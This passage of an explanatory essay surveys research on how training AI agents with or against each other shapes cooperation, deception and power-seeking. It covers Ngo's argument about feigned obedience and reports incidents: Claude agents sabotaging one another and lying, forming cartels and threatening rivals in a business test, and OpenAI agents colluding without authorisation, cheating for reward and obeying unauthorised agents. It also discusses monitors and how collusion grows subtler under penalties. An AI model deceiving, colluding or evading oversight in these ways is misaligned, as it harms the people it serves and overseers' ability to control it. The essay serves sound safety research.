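2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, behaving in ways that made cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the points.
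3. Two such extorters then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

Each agent stops exploiting the other because the other resists, so their cooperation is more like a truce than kindness. It is also less stable than the main result suggests, because pairs of extorters sometimes returned to defection under one of the two learning algorithms. The researchers expect the approach to work for large language models, which also adapt to what they see in a conversation, but tested only small networks on a single game.

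### Winning customers, votes and attention

Businesses will often train a model to win over an audience rather than to beat another player directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned a Qwen and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini said which they preferred, and training made the model more likely to write like the preferred version. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

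| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements increased from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. The models did this even though they had been instructed to stay truthful.

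El and Zou correctly report that Qwen produced 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, but this amounts to about three more posts in a hundred. Misleading sales pitches increased by three or four in a thousand, which is small enough to treat with caution. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated audience only by traits such as age and income, misleading pitches and populism still increased, but disinformation in the campaign statements didn't increase on average. The gains in persuasion were real, at least for sales, where human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

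The rival in each contest was another draft by the same model, and no separate opponent was learning to beat it. The pressure to mislead came from the audience's preferences, so a company with no competitors could produce the same effect by rewarding a model for sales. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence about the danger of rewarding approval than about the effect of training among rivals. Real competitors that learned from each other might increase the pressure to mislead, because an honest seller would lose customers to the others, but the experiment didn't test that.

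### Ten generations of donors

Agents can also inherit a way of treating others from earlier agents, as people inherit customs. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 copies of a language model each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives double that amount. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't return the favour. But a donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, and what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, going back up to three rounds.

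After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. It runs for ten generations in all. Agents pass on their strategies as text, so the model's weights never change.

The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models that were current in 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew over the generations in three runs but did not become established in the other two. The successful runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the others with 44 and 47 per cent, so a small difference at the start may have determined the outcome. With GPT-4o, donations shrank in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs started promisingly, but cooperation then collapsed.

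Letting agents pay to punish a recipient widened the differences. Claude agents hardly ever punished, and on average they did better than before. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection could explain these changes, if generous groups reward generous agents. The changes could also arise if a model tends to write a more generous strategy, or a meaner one, each time it revises another agent's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this second explanation.

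Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to separate the two. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When it charged for each token written and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. In a control where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be chance, but it suggests that rewording alone may change behaviour substantially.

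The agents never learned what the market paid for, so they couldn't have been scheming. Shorter answers survived, and accuracy fell as answers got shorter. Careless arithmetic isn't much of a moral failing, but a market could reduce honesty in the same way if honest answers cost more.

### What models bring to the game

The agents in the donor game differed in generosity before they had interacted with anyone. Newer models differ too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they were similarly good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

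A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability was. But cooperation also varied between models from the same company. It fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

Affonso infers that models learn to reason about games from human text, which is much the same for every developer, and that their willingness to cooperate depends largely on how each developer tunes them afterwards. Tuning can include people's ratings and written principles, such as those Anthropic has used since 2022 to steer its Claude models. This is plausible, but the study only observed finished models, whose developers don't publish everything they do. The comparison is also uneven, because nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies,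 with one trial for each combination, whereas the smaller models also played each other. Among those nine, the gap was narrower, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro at about 56 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.5.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. As far as outsiders can tell, present models get most of their values from human writing and the tuning that follows. Training among other agents is another possible source, and it could have a large effect if it comes last. The models that Piche and colleagues trained had all learned from human text and started with cooperative tendencies, but a selfish reward was enough to override those tendencies.

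### Partners who cannot repay

Most of the cooperation that agents learned from each other in these experiments was reciprocity, meaning that they cooperated with partners who could reward or punish them. People might not be able to reward or punish a much more capable AI, and it would then lose this reason to cooperate with them.

In the worked example, if a person notices a defection and retaliates only with probability *p*, the agent does at least as well by cooperating steadily only when 3*p*δ ≥ 2. Since δ is at most 1, an agent whose defections are caught less than two-thirds of the time does better by defecting, however patient it is. An AI that works faster than people can follow might easily bring the detection rate below two-thirds while they could still, in principle, switch it off.

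The trained agents behaved much as this predicts. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they recognised a partner whose fixed strategy was unlike tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues' agents cooperated with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but took advantage of them when dividing several kinds of goods, earning 134 points to their partners' 102.7. In the coin game the scores were 44.9 and 37.1, a gap that could be due to variation between runs. Their training formula gives no steady reason to do otherwise, because an agent can't learn how to treat a partner from results that the partner can't affect.

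Some models do cooperate even in the last of ten rounds, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time until then. Affonso thinks Claude's choice may be cooperation for its own sake, but allows that the model may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. However, Claude cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner had defected.

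Reputation might protect people who can't retaliate. In the donor game, agents had reason to be generous to strangers because others would see how they behaved. AI agents might treat people well for the same reason, but only if other agents cared how people were treated. Recipients in the donor game were also future donors, which helpless people would not be.

Including weak partners in the training would backfire with an ordinary reward, because the learner would find that exploiting them earns more reward and would get better at it. The reward itself has to change. The software engineer David Bloomin proposes that agents share rewards, on the model of relatives who help each other because they share genes. Suppose an agent counts each of its partner's points as a fraction *s* of its own. If it defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 points and the partner loses 3, so it does better to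 cooperate when 3*s* > 2. When *s* is above two-thirds, it will therefore cooperate with anyone, including a partner who never responds.

Bloomin reports no results, but Piche and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which each agent valued its partner's points as much as its own. In the coin game, these agents earned almost the maximum when they played each other, about 50 points each. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6, so they might not last long in a market that removes the poorest agents.

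Sharing rewards with people would also be harder than sharing them with a simulated partner, because people's interests don't come with a score. Developers would have to estimate those interests, perhaps from what people say they like. But people can like claims that mislead them, as they did when the sales models said a watch case was silicone.

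## The argument that training agents together is the dangerous route

A developer who trains agents together to make them more capable also influences how they treat others, intentionally or not. Ngo thinks this kind of training is one of the more likely routes to AGI and one of the most dangerous. He argued this in several posts in 2020 and 2021, before most of the evidence on either claim existed.

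Four of the claims in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* are about training. Ngo says that training agents together is a likely and dangerous route to general intelligence. He also suggests that standard safety techniques won't work on it, but that it makes some new ones possible. The danger is that the agents could develop traits such as deception, manipulation and hunger for power, which humans plausibly developed by competing with one another. Ngo thinks an AI trained only for a limited job, such as answering questions, would be safer because it would be less inclined to pursue its own goals.

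### From collecting food to running a company

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) explains how training could produce such traits. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers put many agents into a rich simulated world and reward each one for something simple, such as collecting virtual food.
2. The agents compete for the food. Those that work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions collect more of it. Training therefore strengthens these skills, although nobody rewards them directly.
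3. Some behaviour, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, pays off in almost every situation. Training reinforces it so often that it becomes a core motivation, which the agent keeps even when there is no food to win.
4. Developers give the agent a little more training for a real job, and it learns to hide the motivation instead of losing it.

Developers would accept such an arbitrary reward because they want the skills, which are much harder to recognise and reward directly. But the reward gives them little control over what else the agents learn.

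Ngo's example for the last step is an agent that becomes a company's chief executive and whose developers penalise it for hoarding resources for itself. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could keep the desire and realise that the best way to satisfy it in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive during the extra training. Ngo thinks the second response is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that a much longer period of training had reinforced. He compares that goal to people's basic biological drives, which a few years of learning a profession don't remove.

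The third step is the least certain, because behaviour that wins in one simulated world may not carry over to other settings. The hide-and-seek agents' practice at building shelters, for instance, didn't help them with a new building task. More capable learners would probably transfer more of what they learned, but it isn't clear that this would include motives as well as skills.

Ngo later gave a counterexample himself in Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He points out that people have long bred dogs selectively. In a very abstract sense, that selection would reward a dog for taking over the world, but dogs' motivations didn't develop in that direction. A training process can therefore favour a trait in principle without producing it.

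### What ranking and copying add

Ngo's four steps require only a reward and some rivals. Population-based training adds further pressure because it replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, so an agent must outperform others to survive.

Suppose an agent can sabotage a rival's food supply. The rival then collects 5 fewer apples, and the saboteur collects 2 fewer because sabotage takes time. Whether the saboteur benefits depends on how the developers score the agents.

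| Score | Effect of sabotage on the saboteur's score |
|---|---|
| Its own apples | −2 |
| Its lead over the rival it sabotaged | −2 + 5 = +3 |
| Its lead over the average of 29 other agents | −2 + 5/29 ≈ −1.8 |

An agent scored only on the apples it collects has no reason to sabotage a rival here, though it might if removing the rival left it more apples later. If the developers instead score it relative to its victim, sabotage is worth 3 points even when it gains the agent no apples. If they compare it with the average of a large population, the harm barely changes that average, so sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The danger is therefore greatest in contests between two sides, such as capture the flag, where an opponent's loss counts in full.

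Copying also spreads traits that didn't help an agent win, because the copy receives the whole network. If a deceptive agent wins because it has better aim, its deceptiveness spreads along with its aim.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a broader version of this worry in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They think it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in humans, and that competitive training could do the same in AI, especially if developers select systems for how well they perform relative to others. Selection continues after training, when companies and customers decide which models to keep using, copy or discard.

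The researchers list questions that were largely unanswered when they wrote, such as whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether the effects of such training survive later tuning. Ngo's argument depends heavily on the answer to the second question. The few studies they could cite were small. In one, language models became more aggressive bargainers after repeatedly playing a simple negotiation game and criticising their own play.

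### Honesty and solitary ambition

One reader of *Eight claims* objected that honesty also evolved in groups, even if competition among people produced liars. So it isn't obvious that an agent trained alone to please human judges would be less deceptive than one trained with other agents.

Another reader replied that honesty evolved because groups benefit when their members can make believable commitments or penalize lying. A single agent learning from people who don't adapt to it faces no such pressure. This would strengthen the objection, since only training with other agents could then produce honesty the way evolution did. But the same reader thought the conditions for honesty were fragile and expected deception to prevail by default. The experiments on repeated games support this caution, because agents learned to cooperate only with the right mix of partners or a specially designed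 training method.

Even if agents became honest with each other, they might not be honest with people. The discussion quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning. The carrier's own child has an even chance of having the gene, so on average the gene saves five copies of itself for each one it loses. For a first cousin, who has a one in eight chance of carrying it, the gain is only slight. If selection worked on AI agents in a similar way, an agent that took the same risk to save an exact copy of itself would save ten copies for each one lost. A human being carries no copy of the agent's network, so this kind of selection would favour helping copies and give agents no reason to help people.

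A different objection is that an agent might acquire dangerous motives without any rivals. Ngo accepts much of this, writing in *Multi-agent safety* that many of his arguments also apply to a single agent in a complex environment, whose challenges could play the same role as other agents. For example, an animal that has to survive the winter learns to store food whether or not it has competitors. A lone agent could therefore develop a drive to gather resources, but it would have no other agents to deceive or to lead in a coalition.

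An agent trained alone might still treat others badly once it met them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents slightly different goals in a shared codebase, such as converting the same program to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks overeagerness to complete tasks may lead to such conflicts. An agent could become overeager by practising alone.

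### Selecting for obedience

Ngo's fourth claim is that training agents together also creates opportunities to make them safer. He mentions work by Gillian Hadfield and others on agents that learn a group's norms, and "assistance games", which treat training as a game in which a person guides an AI. He himself proposes making obedience one of the things agents learn during the long early stage.

In the simplest version, humans or simulated humans give instructions inside the virtual world, and agents receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that they can't do well just by following their existing motives. For example, an agent that likes to hoard food might be told to give it away. The instructions needn't resemble anything people would want done in the real world, because their purpose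 is to teach obedience itself.

In a later version, Ngo divides the work between a planner and a worker. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it can't complete alone. The worker shares the planner's reward but sees only its short commands. The goal can change in the middle of a task, so the worker has to keep listening, and it works with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey only one. Ngo hopes the worker will end up with no goal except doing what it is asked.

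The main difficulty is the one Ngo raised about the chief executive. A reader pointed out that if an agent already wants to survive and gather resources, it can learn that following instructions helps it do both. That again takes only one more inference, and the agent will behave perfectly for as long as obedience serves those goals. Ngo agreed this was a concern. He hoped it would matter less if obedience training began perhaps a fifth of the way through, before other motives became fixed, rather than at the end. This is reasonable, but the agent must understand instructions before obedience training can begin, and an agent capable of that may already have motives of its own.

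Other agents can also exploit an agent's obedience. Another reader imagined a population that obeys a voice from the sky. Any agent could gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", so the others would learn to distrust every command that didn't sound exactly right. Training would then have to teach agents whom to obey as well as how.

By 2022, Ngo was less inclined to rely on interaction between agents for safety. He told Filan that having many agents makes the safety problem harder, and that researchers should first solve it for a single agent. He also doubted that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out a person's goals by interacting with them, does much to prevent bad motives. He thought it mostly redirects the pressure that produces them.

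### Text came first

The evidence so far counts against Ngo's claim about the most likely route. The first systems with broad abilities learned from text, and the strongest models of 2026 still start that way. Training among other agents comes later, if at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company enables features for delegating work to other agents in only a fraction of its training samples, and that it intends agents to stay isolated in most settings. According to Anderson, public information shows leading companies training models to work as subagents under a directing agent, but not in anything like Ngo's simulated worlds. He expects companies to do more multi-agent training, and to make it more complex, as they give agents larger tasks. Ngo's claim could therefore still be right about later advances.

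This order of training changes the argument about danger. Ngo assumed that a long period of competition would form an agent's motives and that a short period of tuning would cover them up. A language model instead spends the long period training on human writing. By his reasoning, the hardest tendencies to remove should then come from that writing, while those from a little multi-agent training at the end should be relatively shallow. Shallow tendencies can still do harm. For example, a selfish reward made cooperative language models greedy.

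A language model can pick up competitive tendencies from human text without ever competing with anyone. Hammond and colleagues warn that models can learn vengefulness from human data, along with the common mistake of assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. But a language model also learns from what people have written about honesty and fairness, which agents in a simulated world would have to discover for themselves.

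Ngo gives a better reason to prefer text in his interview with Filan. Evolution made humans especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and less specialised for mathematics or research. AI systems might therefore surpass people first at useful, less worrying activities like these last two, which would give people time to use them to make later systems safer. Training on text and mathematical problems fits that hope fairly well, but years of simulated competition for territory would work against it.

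A case from Anthropic suggests that competitive training can still make a language model behave badly. Anderson reports that the company introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents. Claude then began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the new training together with some business-specific training. When it removed both from Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

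This is good evidence that some kinds of training for dealing with rivals can make a model deceptive, though the models may have differed in other ways. It doesn't show whether later tuning would only have taught Claude to hide the behaviour. To test that, Anthropic would have had to keep the training, try to correct its effects, and then check how Claude behaved when it thought nobody was watching.

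### The agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep separate began cooperating in ways nobody had authorised, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. Two of them, cheating to earn a reward and refusing to give up on apparently impossible tasks, don't require other agents. The other two were communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. It found rare cases during training in which agents collaborated despite having no tools for doing so, and the more serious cases became more frequent over one training run.

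This supports part of Ngo's third claim, that training with other agents can have effects the reward was never meant to produce. OpenAI had taught its models to work together in some settings, and they also did so in settings where it had forbidden them to. OpenAI believes the training led to the forbidden cooperation, but its account doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had never trained with others. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, in an apparently milder incident. That could be because both companies train subagents in similar ways, or because ordinary reinforcement learning teaches capable agents to use whatever help they can find.

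The incident is much weaker evidence for the mechanism Ngo described. The multi-agent training that OpenAI blames taught agents to cooperate, not to beat rivals. The agents mostly kept to the narrow aim of passing their tests, so there is no sign that they had been hiding an ambition for power. Some refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. OpenAI also later found that a standard safety technique, its usual monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, would have caught the activity early, but it had not been running that monitoring on these tests.

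The incident is a bigger problem for the proposal to select for obedience. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training models to work as subagents was important in making them defer to other agents. Ngo had similarly worried that agents trained with artificial planners might learn to obey artificial agents in general but not humans. A subagent in a company's training closely resembles Ngo's worker, and these agents too often took instructions from other agents that had no authority to give them.

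The group is also a test of emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues' term for goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members have. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that each try only to keep users engaged but together shift the users' political views. In February 2025, they called this idea speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents of July 2026 achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so they are now an example of an emergent ability. They are a poor example of an emergent goal, because the group's goals were mostly ones its members already had.

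### Safeguards during training

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay on their original task when other agents try to persuade them to leave it. It also rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards address a cause unrelated to other agents, since many of the agents involved in July were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.

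Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with a wide variety of partners, including hostile ones, because an agent that does well among others with similar aims may do badly among strangers. They also suggest, more tentatively, using varied partners in training to teach cooperation. Developers could order the training environments by difficulty, since an agent can't learn complex cooperation until it has mastered simpler kinds.

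Group norms that agents learn to follow and enforce on each other could also help, but they have to protect people explicitly. For example, a group of agents could enforce strict honesty among its members but have no rule against deceiving anyone else.

Even with these measures, agents still need to be tested in groups. Anderson cites work showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group, and another study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Yet he found few group tests in the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Ngo suggested placing agents in unfamiliar simulated worlds with AIs they had never met to see whether they cooperate. Hammond and colleagues would add situations in which an agent seems to be unobserved and could gain by betraying the others, which might reveal an agent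 that obeys only as a means to other goals. Such tests are expensive with large numbers of advanced models, and simulated worlds are hard to make realistic enough for the results to apply outside them.

Penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it colluding can backfire. If collusion still earns a high reward, the agent may learn to collude more subtly. Protecting agents from one another can backfire too. Anthropic partly blamed Claude's lies and cartels on training that was meant to stop other agents from exploiting it.
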